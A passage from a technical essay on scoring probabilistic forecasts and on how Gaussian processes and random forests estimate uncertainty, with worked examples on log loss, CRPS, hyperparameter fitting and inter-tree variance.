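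As an example, this table adds a third forecaster to the ideal and "climatological" forecasters from the simulation in the previous section. The third forecaster knows the mean of every outcome, as the ideal forecaster does, but states half the correct standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
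| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Right mean, half the standard deviation | 0.81 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

The overconfident forecaster knows far more than the climatological one and still scores worse.

### Near-zero variances, means and medians

Random forests are prone to extreme overconfidence. If all trees make nearly the same prediction at some input, the inter-tree variance there is close to zero. Suppose the trees' predictions for a journey have a mean of 21 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the journey takes 23. The standardised error is 20 and the log loss is 199. If another 99 journeys have an average loss of 2.7, this one raises the average to 4.7. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the loss would be almost 20,000 and the average 203, almost all of it due to this one journey. If all trees make the same wrong prediction, the loss is infinite. An analyst can prevent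 this by setting a minimum variance, but then the average depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

A tiny variance can also produce a very good score, because when the prediction is exactly right, the loss falls without limit as the variance shrinks. This matters if the targets are rounded or often take the same value, because a model can then place very high density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty.

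Liu and colleagues encountered the instability when they compared forests with Gaussian processes. Nearly identical tree predictions led to extreme values in the mean, so they reported the median percentage change in log loss over their repeated runs. The median is stable, but it ignores how bad the worst half of the results are. A model that fails disastrously in one run out of five can have the same median as one that never fails. Those failures may be the most important finding for someone who has to rely on the stated uncertainty.

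Taking the median over individual test cases has a further drawback, which is that it is no longer a proper score. Suppose all errors are normal with standard deviation $s$. Half of the squared errors are then below $0.455\,s^2$, and the median log loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{0.455\,s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The median log loss is lowest at $\sigma = 0.67\,s$, so a model can improve it from 1.15 to 1.03 (for $s = 1$) by understating its standard deviation by a third, although its 95% intervals then cover only 81% of the targets. Trimmed means, which Gneiting and Raftery mention as an option, leave out a few of the largest losses and can also be improved by understating the standard deviation, but to a smaller degree. It is safer to report both the mean and the median and to list the cases with very large standardised errors, so that readers can see whether a high mean comes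 from general miscalibration or from a few bad points.

### Percentages, units and signs

A percentage change in log loss is hard to interpret because it depends on the target's units. Multiplying the target by a constant $c$, for instance by switching from centimetres to millimetres, makes the predictive distribution $c$ times as wide and divides its density by $c$, so every log loss rises by $\ln c$. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 and another 0.40, an improvement of 20%. With the target multiplied by 10, both losses rise by 2.30, to 2.80 and 2.70, and the improvement between the same two models is only about 3.6%.

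The log loss can also be negative, because a probability density can be greater than 1. For a perfectly calibrated normal distribution, the expected loss is negative whenever the standard deviation is below 0.24 in the chosen units. The usual formula for a percentage improvement, which Liu and colleagues use, is

$$\frac{\text{loss of baseline} - \text{loss of new model}}{\text{loss of baseline}} \times 100\%$$

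When the baseline loss is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of the percentage improvement. For the five journeys, the baseline is the constant 4.7 minutes and the new model uses the original standard deviations. With times measured in minutes, the loss falls from 2.97 to 2.72, an improvement of 8%. With times in hours, it falls from −1.13 to −1.37, but the formula gives −22%, which looks like a deterioration. If the baseline loss is close to zero, the percentage can take almost any value.

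One of the median improvements that Liu and colleagues report is 188%. A value above 100% arises only when the two losses have opposite signs. The loss may have fallen from 0.50 to −0.44, a large improvement, or risen from −0.50 to 0.44, a large deterioration. The percentage is the same in both cases, so readers need the losses themselves to tell which occurred.

The plain difference between two losses has neither problem, because the constant cancels. A difference of 0.10 means that the better model's density at the observed outcomes was about 10.5% higher on geometric average, whatever the units. Good called the sum of such differences over all cases the "weight of evidence" for one model over another.

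### Distributions with two peaks

The Gaussian formula uses only the mean and variance of the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that it is still a proper score when outcomes are not normal, but no longer strictly proper. The forecaster still needs the right mean and variance to get the best expected score, but knowing the distribution's shape does not improve that score further.

Suppose the commuter's train runs on time on half the mornings, when the journey takes about 20 minutes, and just misses a connection on the other half, when it takes about 40. The standard deviation around each value is 1 minute. Overall, the mean is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 10. A normal distribution with these values looks perfectly calibrated on average, because almost every standardised error is close to plus or minus 1. But its density is highest at 30 minutes, and almost no journeys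 take that long. Its expected log loss is 3.73, compared with 2.11 for the correct two-peaked distribution.

In an example from Lopez-Paz, the true distribution of the target at one input of an artificial dataset had two peaks. The Gaussian process predicted a single bell curve with the correct variance but the wrong shape, while the predictions of the individual trees in a random forest clustered around both peaks. An analyst who reduces the trees' predictions to a mean and a variance, as Liu and colleagues did to compare the models on the same basis, loses the two peaks before computing any score.

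However, the trees' predictions can form two clusters even when there is only one kind of outcome. In the earlier example of four mornings, some trees might cut just before 7:30 and predict about 35 minutes for a 7:30 departure, while others cut just after it and predict about 21. The true average could still lie between these values, and the clusters would then reflect only uncertainty about where the journey time starts to rise.

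### The continuous ranked probability score

The main alternative to the log loss is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. It compares the cumulative distribution function $F$, the stated probability that the target is at most $x$, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the value $y$ that occurred:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[\,y \le x\,]\right)^2 dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

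In the second form, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution. The score is the average distance of the draws from the outcome, minus half their average distance from each other. For a normal distribution with standardised error $z$, it becomes

$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The CRPS has the same units as the target. The 37-minute journey, with a stated mean of 30 and standard deviation of 5, scores 4.5 minutes. If a model states no uncertainty at all, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

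For large misses, the CRPS is approximately the absolute error minus $0.56\,\sigma$, so it grows only linearly with the miss. The forest that predicted 21 minutes with a small standard deviation, when the journey took 23, has a CRPS of 1.9 minutes and a log loss of 199. Shrinking its standard deviation further would not raise the CRPS above 2 minutes.

The two scores even disagree about which direction of error is worse. With a correct mean, the expected CRPS is $\sqrt{2(\sigma^2 + s^2)/\pi} - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which gives the following costs:

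| Stated standard deviation | Excess log loss | Excess CRPS (in units of the true standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the true value | 47.2 | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Double | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Ten times | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Halving the standard deviation worsens the log loss more than doubling it does, while the reverse holds for the CRPS. Both scores are proper, which guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper scores can rank imperfect models differently even with unlimited data.

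For the weather forecasts, the log loss was lowest when Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread of the five runs by 2.41, but the CRPS was lowest at 1.62. They attribute the gap to a number of cases in which the five runs agreed almost perfectly but were wrong. The log loss in these few cases was so high that reducing it justified widening all 16,015 distributions. The central 90% intervals had the right coverage at a factor of 2.11. A forest that relies on inter-tree variance has much the same problem as the five runs, so its rank against a Gaussian process may depend on the score.

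Gneiting and Raftery consider the CRPS an attractive alternative because it is less sensitive to extreme cases. Duan, Avati and colleagues (2020) likewise describe it as the robust option in *NGBoost*, a paper on another tree-based method. The CRPS rewards probability placed near the observed value, whereas the log loss depends only on the density at that value. Percentage changes in the CRPS are also meaningful, because its lowest possible value is zero and a change of units multiplies every score by the same factor. An analyst can compute it directly from the tree predictions, treated as draws from the predictive distribution, without first fitting a normal distribution to them.

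The log loss has the advantage when the noise varies across the inputs. Its excess depends only on the ratio of stated to true standard deviation, so a model that states half the true standard deviation has an excess of 0.81 whether the true standard deviation is 1 minute or 10. Under the CRPS, the same mistake adds ten times as much to the score in the noisy region as in the quiet one, so the noisy region dominates the average. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of the CRPS that corrects for this. The log loss's heavy penalty for confident errors can also be an advantage. If an engineer will skip a safety test whenever the stated uncertainty is small, a confident prediction that misses by twenty standard deviations should weigh heavily in the choice of model. The CRPS penalizes such a miss little more than an ordinary error of the same size.

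## How a Gaussian process computes its uncertainty and when it is wrong

A Gaussian process computes its uncertainty using a standard rule for normal distributions. Suppose two quantities are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. Observing the value $y$ of the first changes the mean of the second to $ry$ and its variance to $1 - r^2$. If $r = 0.6$, the variance falls from 1 to 0.64. A Gaussian process applies the same rule with all $n$ training targets as the observed quantities and the function's value at a new input as the unobserved one.

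### The posterior mean and variance

For a new input $x_*$, the posterior mean and variance of the function are

$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + k_*^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1}(y - m)$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \tau^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $y$ holds the training targets and $m$ is the prior mean, which is often zero. The vector $k_*$ holds the kernel's covariances between the new input and each training input, and the matrix $K$ holds the covariances between every pair of training inputs. The noise variance is $\tau^2$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, so adding $\tau^2 I$ to $K$ adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry. $k(x_*, x_*)$ is the variance before any data arrive, called the signal variance, and the data can only reduce it.

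The inverse matrix corrects for redundancy among training points. Two points close together carry much the same information, so the second reduces the variance less than the first.

The two training points from the first section have targets 0 and 1 at inputs 0 and 1. With a squared exponential kernel, a length scale and signal variance both equal to 1, and no noise, the correlation between the two training values is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$. The function's value at 0.5 has a correlation of 0.882 with each of them. Either point alone would reduce the variance there by $0.882^2 = 0.78$. Together they reduce it by $2 \times 0.78 / 1.607 = 0.97$, which leaves a variance of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

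| Input | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The standard deviation is zero at the training points. At input 3, it has risen almost to its prior value of 1, and the mean is falling towards its prior value of 0. By input 5, the two observations have no practical effect on the prediction.

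The result at input 0.8 is less reassuring because the step function from the first section, which jumps at 0.9, is 0 there, almost eight standard deviations below the posterior mean. The distribution at 0.8 is narrow because the squared exponential kernel makes steps practically impossible. Two data points could hardly rule out a step by themselves.

### The function and a new observation

The variance $v(x_*)$ is that of the function's value at $x_*$, and a new measurement there has predictive variance $v(x_*) + \tau^2$. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation at input 1 is 0.10 for the function and 0.14 for a new measurement.

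Repeated measurements reduce only the first part, as with the commuter's sixteen trips at 6:30. *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes* (2016) derives the variance of the function after $n$ measurements at a single input:

$$v = \frac{\tau^2 \sigma_f^2}{n\sigma_f^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the signal variance. With $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the function's standard deviation after a hundred measurements is 0.01. An analyst who divides test errors, which are typically about 0.1, by this figure will find a mean squared standardised error of about 100 and wrongly conclude that the model is wildly overconfident. Some software returns the variance of the function by default and some that of a new observation.

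### How the targets affect the variance

The formula for $v(x_*)$ contains the training inputs but not the training targets. With the same hyperparameters, raising the target at input 1 from 1 to 100 would raise the mean at 0.5 from 0.55 to 55 but leave the standard deviation at 0.17.

On the commuter's four mornings, departures at 7:00, 7:20, 7:40 and 8:00 took 20, 22, 34 and 36 minutes, so the travel time jumps between 7:20 and 7:40. With a length scale of 20 minutes and no noise, the posterior standard deviation is 10% of its prior value at 7:30 and 12% at 7:10. The Gaussian process's uncertainty is lower in the middle of the jump than in the nearly flat stretch before it, because 7:30 has two training points on each side and 7:10 has only one before it.

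The targets influence the variance only through the hyperparameters. *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026), on estimating integrals with Gaussian processes, makes the same point: the variance does not depend directly on the observed values, so it can measure uncertainty only if the analyst estimates the kernel from the data. The usual method is to choose the hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood, whose logarithm is

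$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y-m)^\top (K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|K+\tau^2 I| - \tfrac{n}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The first term is higher for hyperparameters that fit the targets well. The second contains the determinant of the covariance matrix and, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains, penalises kernels that allow too many possible functions. If the model predicted the training targets one at a time, each from those before it, its total log loss would be exactly $-\ln p(y)$, the negative of the whole expression.

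If the length scale is fixed and there is no noise, the signal variance that maximises this expression is

$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{n}(y-m)^\top R^{-1}(y-m)$$

where $R$ is the matrix of correlations. This is a single number for the whole dataset. The table compares the four mornings with an imaginary set in which the journey time rises steadily, setting the prior mean to the average of the four times in each case:

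| Journey times (minutes) | Estimated signal standard deviation | Standard deviation at 7:10 | Standard deviation at 7:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 22, 24, 26 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 20, 22, 34, 36 | 6.8 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The jump triples the model's uncertainty everywhere, including at 7:10, where nothing unusual happened. At 7:30 the model predicts 28 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the journey time jumps from about 22 to about 34 minutes when the schools open, the true value at 7:30 is nearly nine standard deviations from the prediction.

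An overall scale is relatively easy to estimate. If the correlations are right, $\hat\sigma_f^2$ has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For 20 points this is 32%, or about 16% for the standard deviation. By the formula in the previous section, an error of 16% raises the log loss by only about 0.03. The scale is also easy to correct, because multiplying the signal and noise variances by the same factor changes the stated variance but not the mean. Christiansen, Rønne and Hammer (2024) obtained well-calibrated uncertainties for the energies of gold clusters in this way in *Efficient ensemble uncertainty estimation in Gaussian Processes Regression*, with 225 structures for training and 25 for tuning.

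### Estimating hyperparameters from few points

Length scales are harder to pin down. For the two-point dataset, with the signal variance still fixed at 1, the marginal likelihood is highest as the length scale shrinks towards zero, because targets of 0 and 1 are about as far apart as two unrelated values would be. But it hardly falls until the length scale exceeds 1:

| Length scale | Likelihood relative to the highest | Standard deviation at 0.5 | Mean at 2 | Standard deviation at 2 |
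|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 1.57 | 0.30 |

The first two length scales fit the data almost equally well, but the standard deviations they give at 0.5 differ by a factor of more than three. An analyst who puts a single length scale into the formulas gets a variance that is correct only if that length scale is correct, because the variance does not include uncertainty about the length scale.

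Two equal targets produce a more extreme failure. Suppose both targets are 1, and let $a$ be the correlation between the two function values. The quadratic form in the marginal likelihood is $2/(1+a)$, which stays between 1 and 2. The determinant is $1 - a^2$, which goes to zero as the length scale grows, so the likelihood increases without limit. The best length scale is therefore infinite, which makes the posterior standard deviation zero at every input, even though there are only two measurements.

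Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that this happens with any two or more noise-free observations that all differ from the prior mean by the same constant. Their proof covers a broad family of common kernels, and the squared exponential for a single input variable. It still happens when one also estimates the signal variance, or replaces the marginal likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores the prediction of each training point from all the others. Such data can arise when two computer models of the same process differ by a constant, or when an optimiser is searching a flat region.

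Adding a noise term keeps the variance above zero, but the variance can still be too small far from the data. Karvonen and Oates show that, with $n$ points, a signal variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of the function tends to $1/(1 + n/\tau^2)$ at every input as the length scale grows. For 20 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the function's standard deviation tends to 0.11. In their numerical experiment with three points, the fitted length scale became infinite once the assumed noise was large enough, even when the targets were not constant. So if twenty noisy journeys between 7:00 and 8:00 show no visible trend, the fitted model may give almost the same uncertainty for a departure at 3:00 in the morning as for one at 7:30.

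The software also matters, because the marginal likelihood can have several peaks. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared the default settings of two software packages, GPyTorch and their own GP+, which starts the search for hyperparameters from 16 places and keeps the best result. They ran 3,170 simulations, mostly on standard engineering test functions with 4 to 80 inputs, using five or twenty training points per input. On one test function, many of the GPyTorch fits predicted little more than the mean of the data, but GP+ avoided this by searching better. Both packages maximise the same kind of likelihood, so an analyst who sees a nearly constant prediction should restart the search before concluding that the inputs are uninformative.

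Johnson and colleagues also tried fitting by leave-one-out cross-validation. With the smaller training sets, this gave the worst uncertainty estimates of all the methods on all but one test function. Its intervals were narrower than those from the marginal likelihood and missed the targets too often. But it produced the best models on some of the larger training sets, so the weakness seems specific to small samples.

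### Averaging over hyperparameters

The alternative to a single best setting is to average the predictions over all plausible settings, weighting each by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The variance of the result has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \text{mean of the variances} + \text{variance of the means}$$

Suppose the three length scales in the table are the only candidates and equally probable beforehand. Their weights are then 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16. At input 2, the mean of the variances is 0.66 and the variance of the means is 0.26, so the total variance is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.96. Using only a length scale of 1 would give a standard deviation of 0.74, and using only a length scale of 2 would give 0.30.

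*The cosmic tetrarchy* (2026), which applies Gaussian processes to cosmological distances, calls averaging more conservative than a point estimate because of the second term. This is usually true, but in the example, a length scale of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.99, slightly higher than averaging gives.

Most analysts still use a point estimate of the hyperparameters because the average over all settings has no closed form. *Work While They Sleep* (2026) explains that this is because the hyperparameters enter the likelihood through the inverse and determinant of a matrix. Analysts can approximate the average by drawing many settings at random in proportion to their weights and computing a separate prediction for each. *Machine learning for in-situ composition mapping in a self-driving magnetron sputtering system* (2025) used 1,024 draws. For a few dozen training points, this takes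 so little computation that computing time is a weak reason to use a point estimate instead.

The choice of prior is a more serious difficulty. *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (2025) describes averaging as often better calibrated than maximum likelihood, but calls the need to specify priors a key limitation. When the likelihood is as flat as in the table, the prior largely determines the result. An engineer who knows that the output cannot change much within a tenth of the input range should put that knowledge into the prior. An engineer without such knowledge can at least use averaging to see how much the prediction depends on the length scale.

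### Wrong assumptions

Averaging over length scales does not help if no single length scale suits the whole function. If a function is flat in one region and steep in another, the marginal likelihood is highest at an intermediate length scale, so the stated uncertainty tends to be too large in the flat region and too small near the steep one. Johnson and colleagues fitted 20 noise-free points from five functions of a single input. Their Gaussian processes tracked the points closely but failed to capture jumps and uneven smoothness.

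The marginal likelihood of a single model can't be used to detect this, because it measures only how well the chosen kernel can explain the data. Comparing marginal likelihoods across several kernels is more informative. In the regression tests of Johnson and colleagues, the model with the highest marginal likelihood also had the best or nearly the best test performance. This pattern did not hold on most of their classification datasets, so they advise against relying on marginal likelihood alone.

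A similar problem arises when inputs of different kinds share a length scale. Suppose the commuter records the temperature as well as the departure time, and temperature has no effect. A morning that differs from a recorded one only in temperature, by two length scales, has a correlation of just 0.14 with it. The recorded morning then reduces the variance by only 2%, although the expected outcome is the same on both mornings. The usual solution is to give each input its own length scale, which maximizing the marginal likelihood can make very long for inputs that have no effect. But a dataset with ten inputs then has ten length scales to estimate, plus the signal and noise variances, perhaps from fifty points. If an input happens to show no effect in those fifty points, its estimated length scale may be so long that the computed uncertainty does not rise when a new case has a value of that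 input far outside the training range.

The third common mistake is to assume that the noise variance is the same everywhere. If the noise is larger in one region, the single estimated variance will be too low there and too high elsewhere. The standard model also assumes normal noise, so one outlier can raise the noise estimate for every prediction or shorten the length scale until the function passes through the outlier.

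### Duplicate rows

Exact copies in the training data can make the estimated noise collapse to zero. Suppose a row with input $x$ and target $y$ appears twice, the prior mean is 0 and the signal variance is 1. Consider the marginal likelihood as a sequence of predictions, one row at a time. After the first copy, the function at $x$ has mean $y/(1+\tau^2)$ and variance $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$. The predictive distribution for the second copy adds the noise:

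$$\text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2} + \tau^2 \approx 2\tau^2, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{y\,\tau^2}{1+\tau^2} \approx y\,\tau^2$$

As $\tau$ goes to zero, the error shrinks faster than the standard deviation, so the standardised error also goes to zero. The density at the second copy is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi \cdot 2\tau^2}} = \frac{0.28}{\tau}$$

This density grows without limit. The densities of the other rows approach fixed positive values, because a noise-free Gaussian process can pass through any set of points with distinct inputs. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these densities, so it also grows without limit, even if the other rows are obviously noisy.

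If the two targets differ by $d$, the density contains an extra factor of about $e^{-d^2/(4\tau^2)}$, which goes to zero much faster than $1/\tau$ grows as $\tau$ shrinks. Genuine repeat measurements are therefore harmless, and they are the best evidence a dataset can contain about the noise. *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes* proves that, with the other hyperparameters fixed, the estimated noise increases with the spread of the repeated measurements.

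The same paper shows that the collapse can happen without literal copies. One of its examples assumes the function is a sum of two terms, one for each input. The values at three corners of a rectangle then determine the value at the fourth, so the fourth acts as a copy. When the seven targets agreed with this assumption, the estimated noise variance fell to $10^{-12}$, the lowest value the software allowed. Changing one target from −2 to 2 raised the estimate to 1.91.

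A single stray duplicate will often do no visible damage, but a spreadsheet merged with an older version of itself can ruin the noise estimate. Suppose a dataset has 50 distinct rows, with targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a sensible model leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The degenerate alternative has no noise and a length scale so short that it treats distinct rows as unrelated. Its log likelihood on the distinct rows is about 35 units lower than the sensible model's, and its fit to the copies has to make up the difference. With one copy, this requires a noise standard deviation below about $10^{-15}$, which most software rules out, but with ten copies 0.02 is enough.

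Before fitting, an analyst should remove copies that are clerical errors. A lower limit on the noise variance helps if any remain, although the fitted value may then equal the limit. The analyst must also remove such copies before any random split into training and test data. If one copy is in each set, the model predicts the test copy almost perfectly with a tiny variance, and the log loss looks far better than it should.

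### Predictively oriented posteriors

A recent method tries to make the uncertainty robust to wrong assumptions without changing the kernel. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over functions that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ln p(y_i \mid f)\, Q(df) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$$

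where $\Pi$ is the prior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, which penalises departures from the prior. Their method minimises a slightly different expression:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \int p(y_i \mid f)\, Q(df) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$$

The new posterior differs from the ordinary one only in that it averages the functions' predictions before taking the logarithm to score them, rather than scoring each function separately and averaging the scores.

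The commuter's train, with its journeys of about 20 or 40 minutes and a noise standard deviation of 1, shows the difference. A function that always predicts 20 has an average log loss of about 101, and one that always predicts 30 has about 51. The ordinary posterior prefers the second and, with enough data, concentrates on it. An equal mixture of a function at 20 and a function at 40 has a log loss of 2.11, and only the new expression gives credit for that. (Re-estimating the noise would help the ordinary model, but only to 3.73.)

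The extra flexibility can make the estimated noise go to zero, much as duplicate rows do, because with enough functions in the mixture, at least one can pass close to each training point. Lau and colleagues prevent this by setting aside 30% of the training data to estimate the noise. In a dataset of 103 rows with a fifth reserved for testing, that is about 25 rows.

The first tests of the method used artificial data with known flaws. The method had a lower log loss than a standard Gaussian process when a block of training points was shifted, when the noise was larger in one region, and when the data followed two branches. When the standard model's assumptions were correct, the two methods converged as the training set grew from 100 points towards 400.

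The second test used traffic speeds from sensors on San Jose freeways. With 200 training sensors, the log loss was 1.13 for the standard Gaussian process and 1.00 for the new method. With 275 sensors, the values were 1.11 and 0.89. The two methods predicted almost identical speeds, so nearly all of the gain came from the uncertainty estimates. The standard model's predicted standard deviation was about the same everywhere except where sensors were sparse, while the new method's varied considerably from road to road.

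The third test covered 16 public regression datasets, with ten random splits each. These are the average log losses on seven of the smaller ones, with standardised targets:

| Dataset | Rows | Standard Gaussian process | Predictively oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete slump | 103 | −1.30 | −1.65 |
| Machine | 209 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Auto MPG | 392 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Housing | 506 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
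| Stock | 536 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Energy | 768 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The log loss also fell on an eighth small dataset, of 159 cars, and on all eight larger ones. It did not fall on the machine and stock data, where the standard model's errors were already close to normal. The largest gain in the table, 0.35 for concrete slump, is also the least certain, because each test set had only about 21 rows and the standard model's average had a standard error of 0.17.

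Both methods used the same kernel hyperparameters, estimated by maximum marginal likelihood, so the new method's gains did not come from accounting for uncertainty about the length scales. The experiments did not include training sets of 20 or 50 points, where that uncertainty is greatest. Lau and colleagues also compared their method with an explicit mixture of several Gaussian processes, using the test data to choose the number of components, which gave the mixture an advantage. Their method was better on six of the 16 datasets, about equal on five and worse on five. On the housing data, the mixture beat the new method by more than 0.1, a larger margin than the new method's gain over the standard Gaussian process.

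## What disagreement between trees measures

The usual measure of a random forest's uncertainty is the inter-tree variance, the variance of the individual trees' predictions at one input. If $t_b(x)$ is the prediction of tree $b$ and $\bar t(x)$ is the average over all $B$ trees, the inter-tree variance is

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(t_b(x) - \bar t(x)\right)^2$$

Adding trees brings the estimate of $v(x)$ closer to the value that all possible bootstrap samples and random choices would give, but does not shrink $v(x)$ itself.

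For the dataset with targets 0 and 1 at inputs 0 and 1, it is easy to list every bootstrap sample:

| Targets in the sample | Probability | Prediction below 0.5 | Prediction above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

At input 1, three quarters of the trees predict 1 and the rest predict 0. The forest's prediction is therefore 0.75, and the inter-tree variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/16, a standard deviation of 0.43. These values are the same at inputs 3 and 300 because no tree has a cut above 0.5. The Gaussian process in the previous section had a standard deviation of 0 at input 1 and 0.99 at input 3. If the true function is a straight line, its value is more than five of the forest's standard deviations from the prediction at input 3 and almost 700 at input 300.

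If a forest has a single input and its trees split only between training points, both the prediction and the variance between trees stay constant beyond the outermost training point. Every tree predicts an average of training targets, so the standard deviation of the trees' predictions in a large forest can't exceed half the range of those targets, however little information the data contain about the new case.

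### Where disagreement enters the error

O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, works out how much of a forest's error comes from the trees' disagreement. The training inputs stay fixed, while the training targets and the forest's random choices vary. If one adds the squared bias, which O'Connell leaves out, the expected squared error for a new observation is

$$\text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + C(x) + \frac{v(x)}{B}$$

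where $v(x)$ now stands for its average over training targets. $C(x)$ is the covariance between the predictions of two trees. It is also the variance that a forest with infinitely many trees would still have if somebody measured new targets at the same inputs.

The inter-tree variance appears only in the last term, divided by the number of trees. That term is the simulation error, or how much the prediction would change if the analyst regrew the forest from the same data with a different random seed. For the two-point dataset and 500 trees, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875/500} \approx 0.02$. Growing more trees can make this error as small as desired, but it doesn't change the other three terms.

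In a simulation with 400 cases and ten inputs, O'Connell drew 300 sets of targets and measured how much the forest's predictions varied between them. As the number of trees grew, this variance levelled off within 1.3% of a separate estimate of the covariance between trees' predictions. The covariance persists because all trees learn from the same targets, so an error in one target shifts many of their predictions in the same direction. Similar cuts contribute to the covariance by leading trees to average the same targets. O'Connell argues that similar cuts produce covariance even between trees that share no cases, but the predictions of such trees are independent if the noise in their cases is independent, however similar their cuts.

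An analyst who uses the undivided $v(x)$ as a predictive variance therefore assumes that it approximates the sum of the other terms. This assumption has some justification, because bootstrap samples resemble new training sets. The accuracy of the approximation depends mostly on leaf size.

### Forests trained on pure noise

Suppose fifty training targets are pure noise with variance $\tau^2$, and the trees make no cuts. Each tree predicts the average of its bootstrap sample, and a large forest predicts the average of all fifty targets. The inter-tree variance is the variance of the bootstrap averages, about $\tau^2/50$. A new observation differs from the forest's prediction by its own noise, with variance $\tau^2$, and by the error in the average, with variance $\tau^2/50$. The total error variance is $51\tau^2/50$, about 50 times the inter-tree variance. If the noise is normal, nominal 95%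 intervals based on the inter-tree variance cover about 21% of new observations.

In this forest, the variance between trees is almost exactly the forest's sampling variance, which is how much its predictions would vary across new training sets. It does not include the noise in a new observation.

Now let the trees grow until every leaf holds a single case. With one input, each cut lies midway between two neighbouring cases, so a tree predicts the target of the nearest case in its bootstrap sample. About 64% of the trees have the nearest case in their sample, and the others use the second nearest or one further away. The trees now disagree by as much as individual noisy targets do. Let $w_i$ be the share of trees that predict the target of case $i$, and let $S = \sum_i w_i^2$. On average over the noise,

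$$v = \tau^2(1 - S), \qquad \text{sampling variance} = \tau^2 S, \qquad \text{error variance} = \tau^2(1 + S)$$

These formulas hold if the cuts do not depend on the targets, which is the case here. $S$ is about 0.47 with fifty cases. With many inputs and a random choice among them at each cut, the trees may use more of the cases. If they spread evenly over ten cases, $S$ is 0.1. The table gives all variances as multiples of the noise variance:

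| Forest | Inter-tree variance | Sampling variance | Error variance of a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| One case per leaf, one input | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| One case per leaf, spread over ten cases | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

In the last row, the inter-tree variance is nine times the forest's sampling variance, because most of the differences between trees cancel when the forest averages them. The inter-tree variance is also fairly close to the error variance of a new observation, because the scatter of ten noisy targets estimates the noise reasonably well.

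Adding an estimate of the noise variance to the inter-tree variance, by analogy with Gaussian processes, gives the right answer for the forest without cuts and nearly the right one for the forest in the second row (1.53 instead of 1.47). For the last forest it gives 1.90 instead of 1.10, because the inter-tree variance already contains most of the noise.

None of these figures includes bias, because the true function in the example is flat. On real data, trees with large leaves flatten peaks and steep climbs, so they all err in the same direction. The average has the same bias as the individual trees, and their disagreement does not measure it.

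### Estimating the forest's sampling variance

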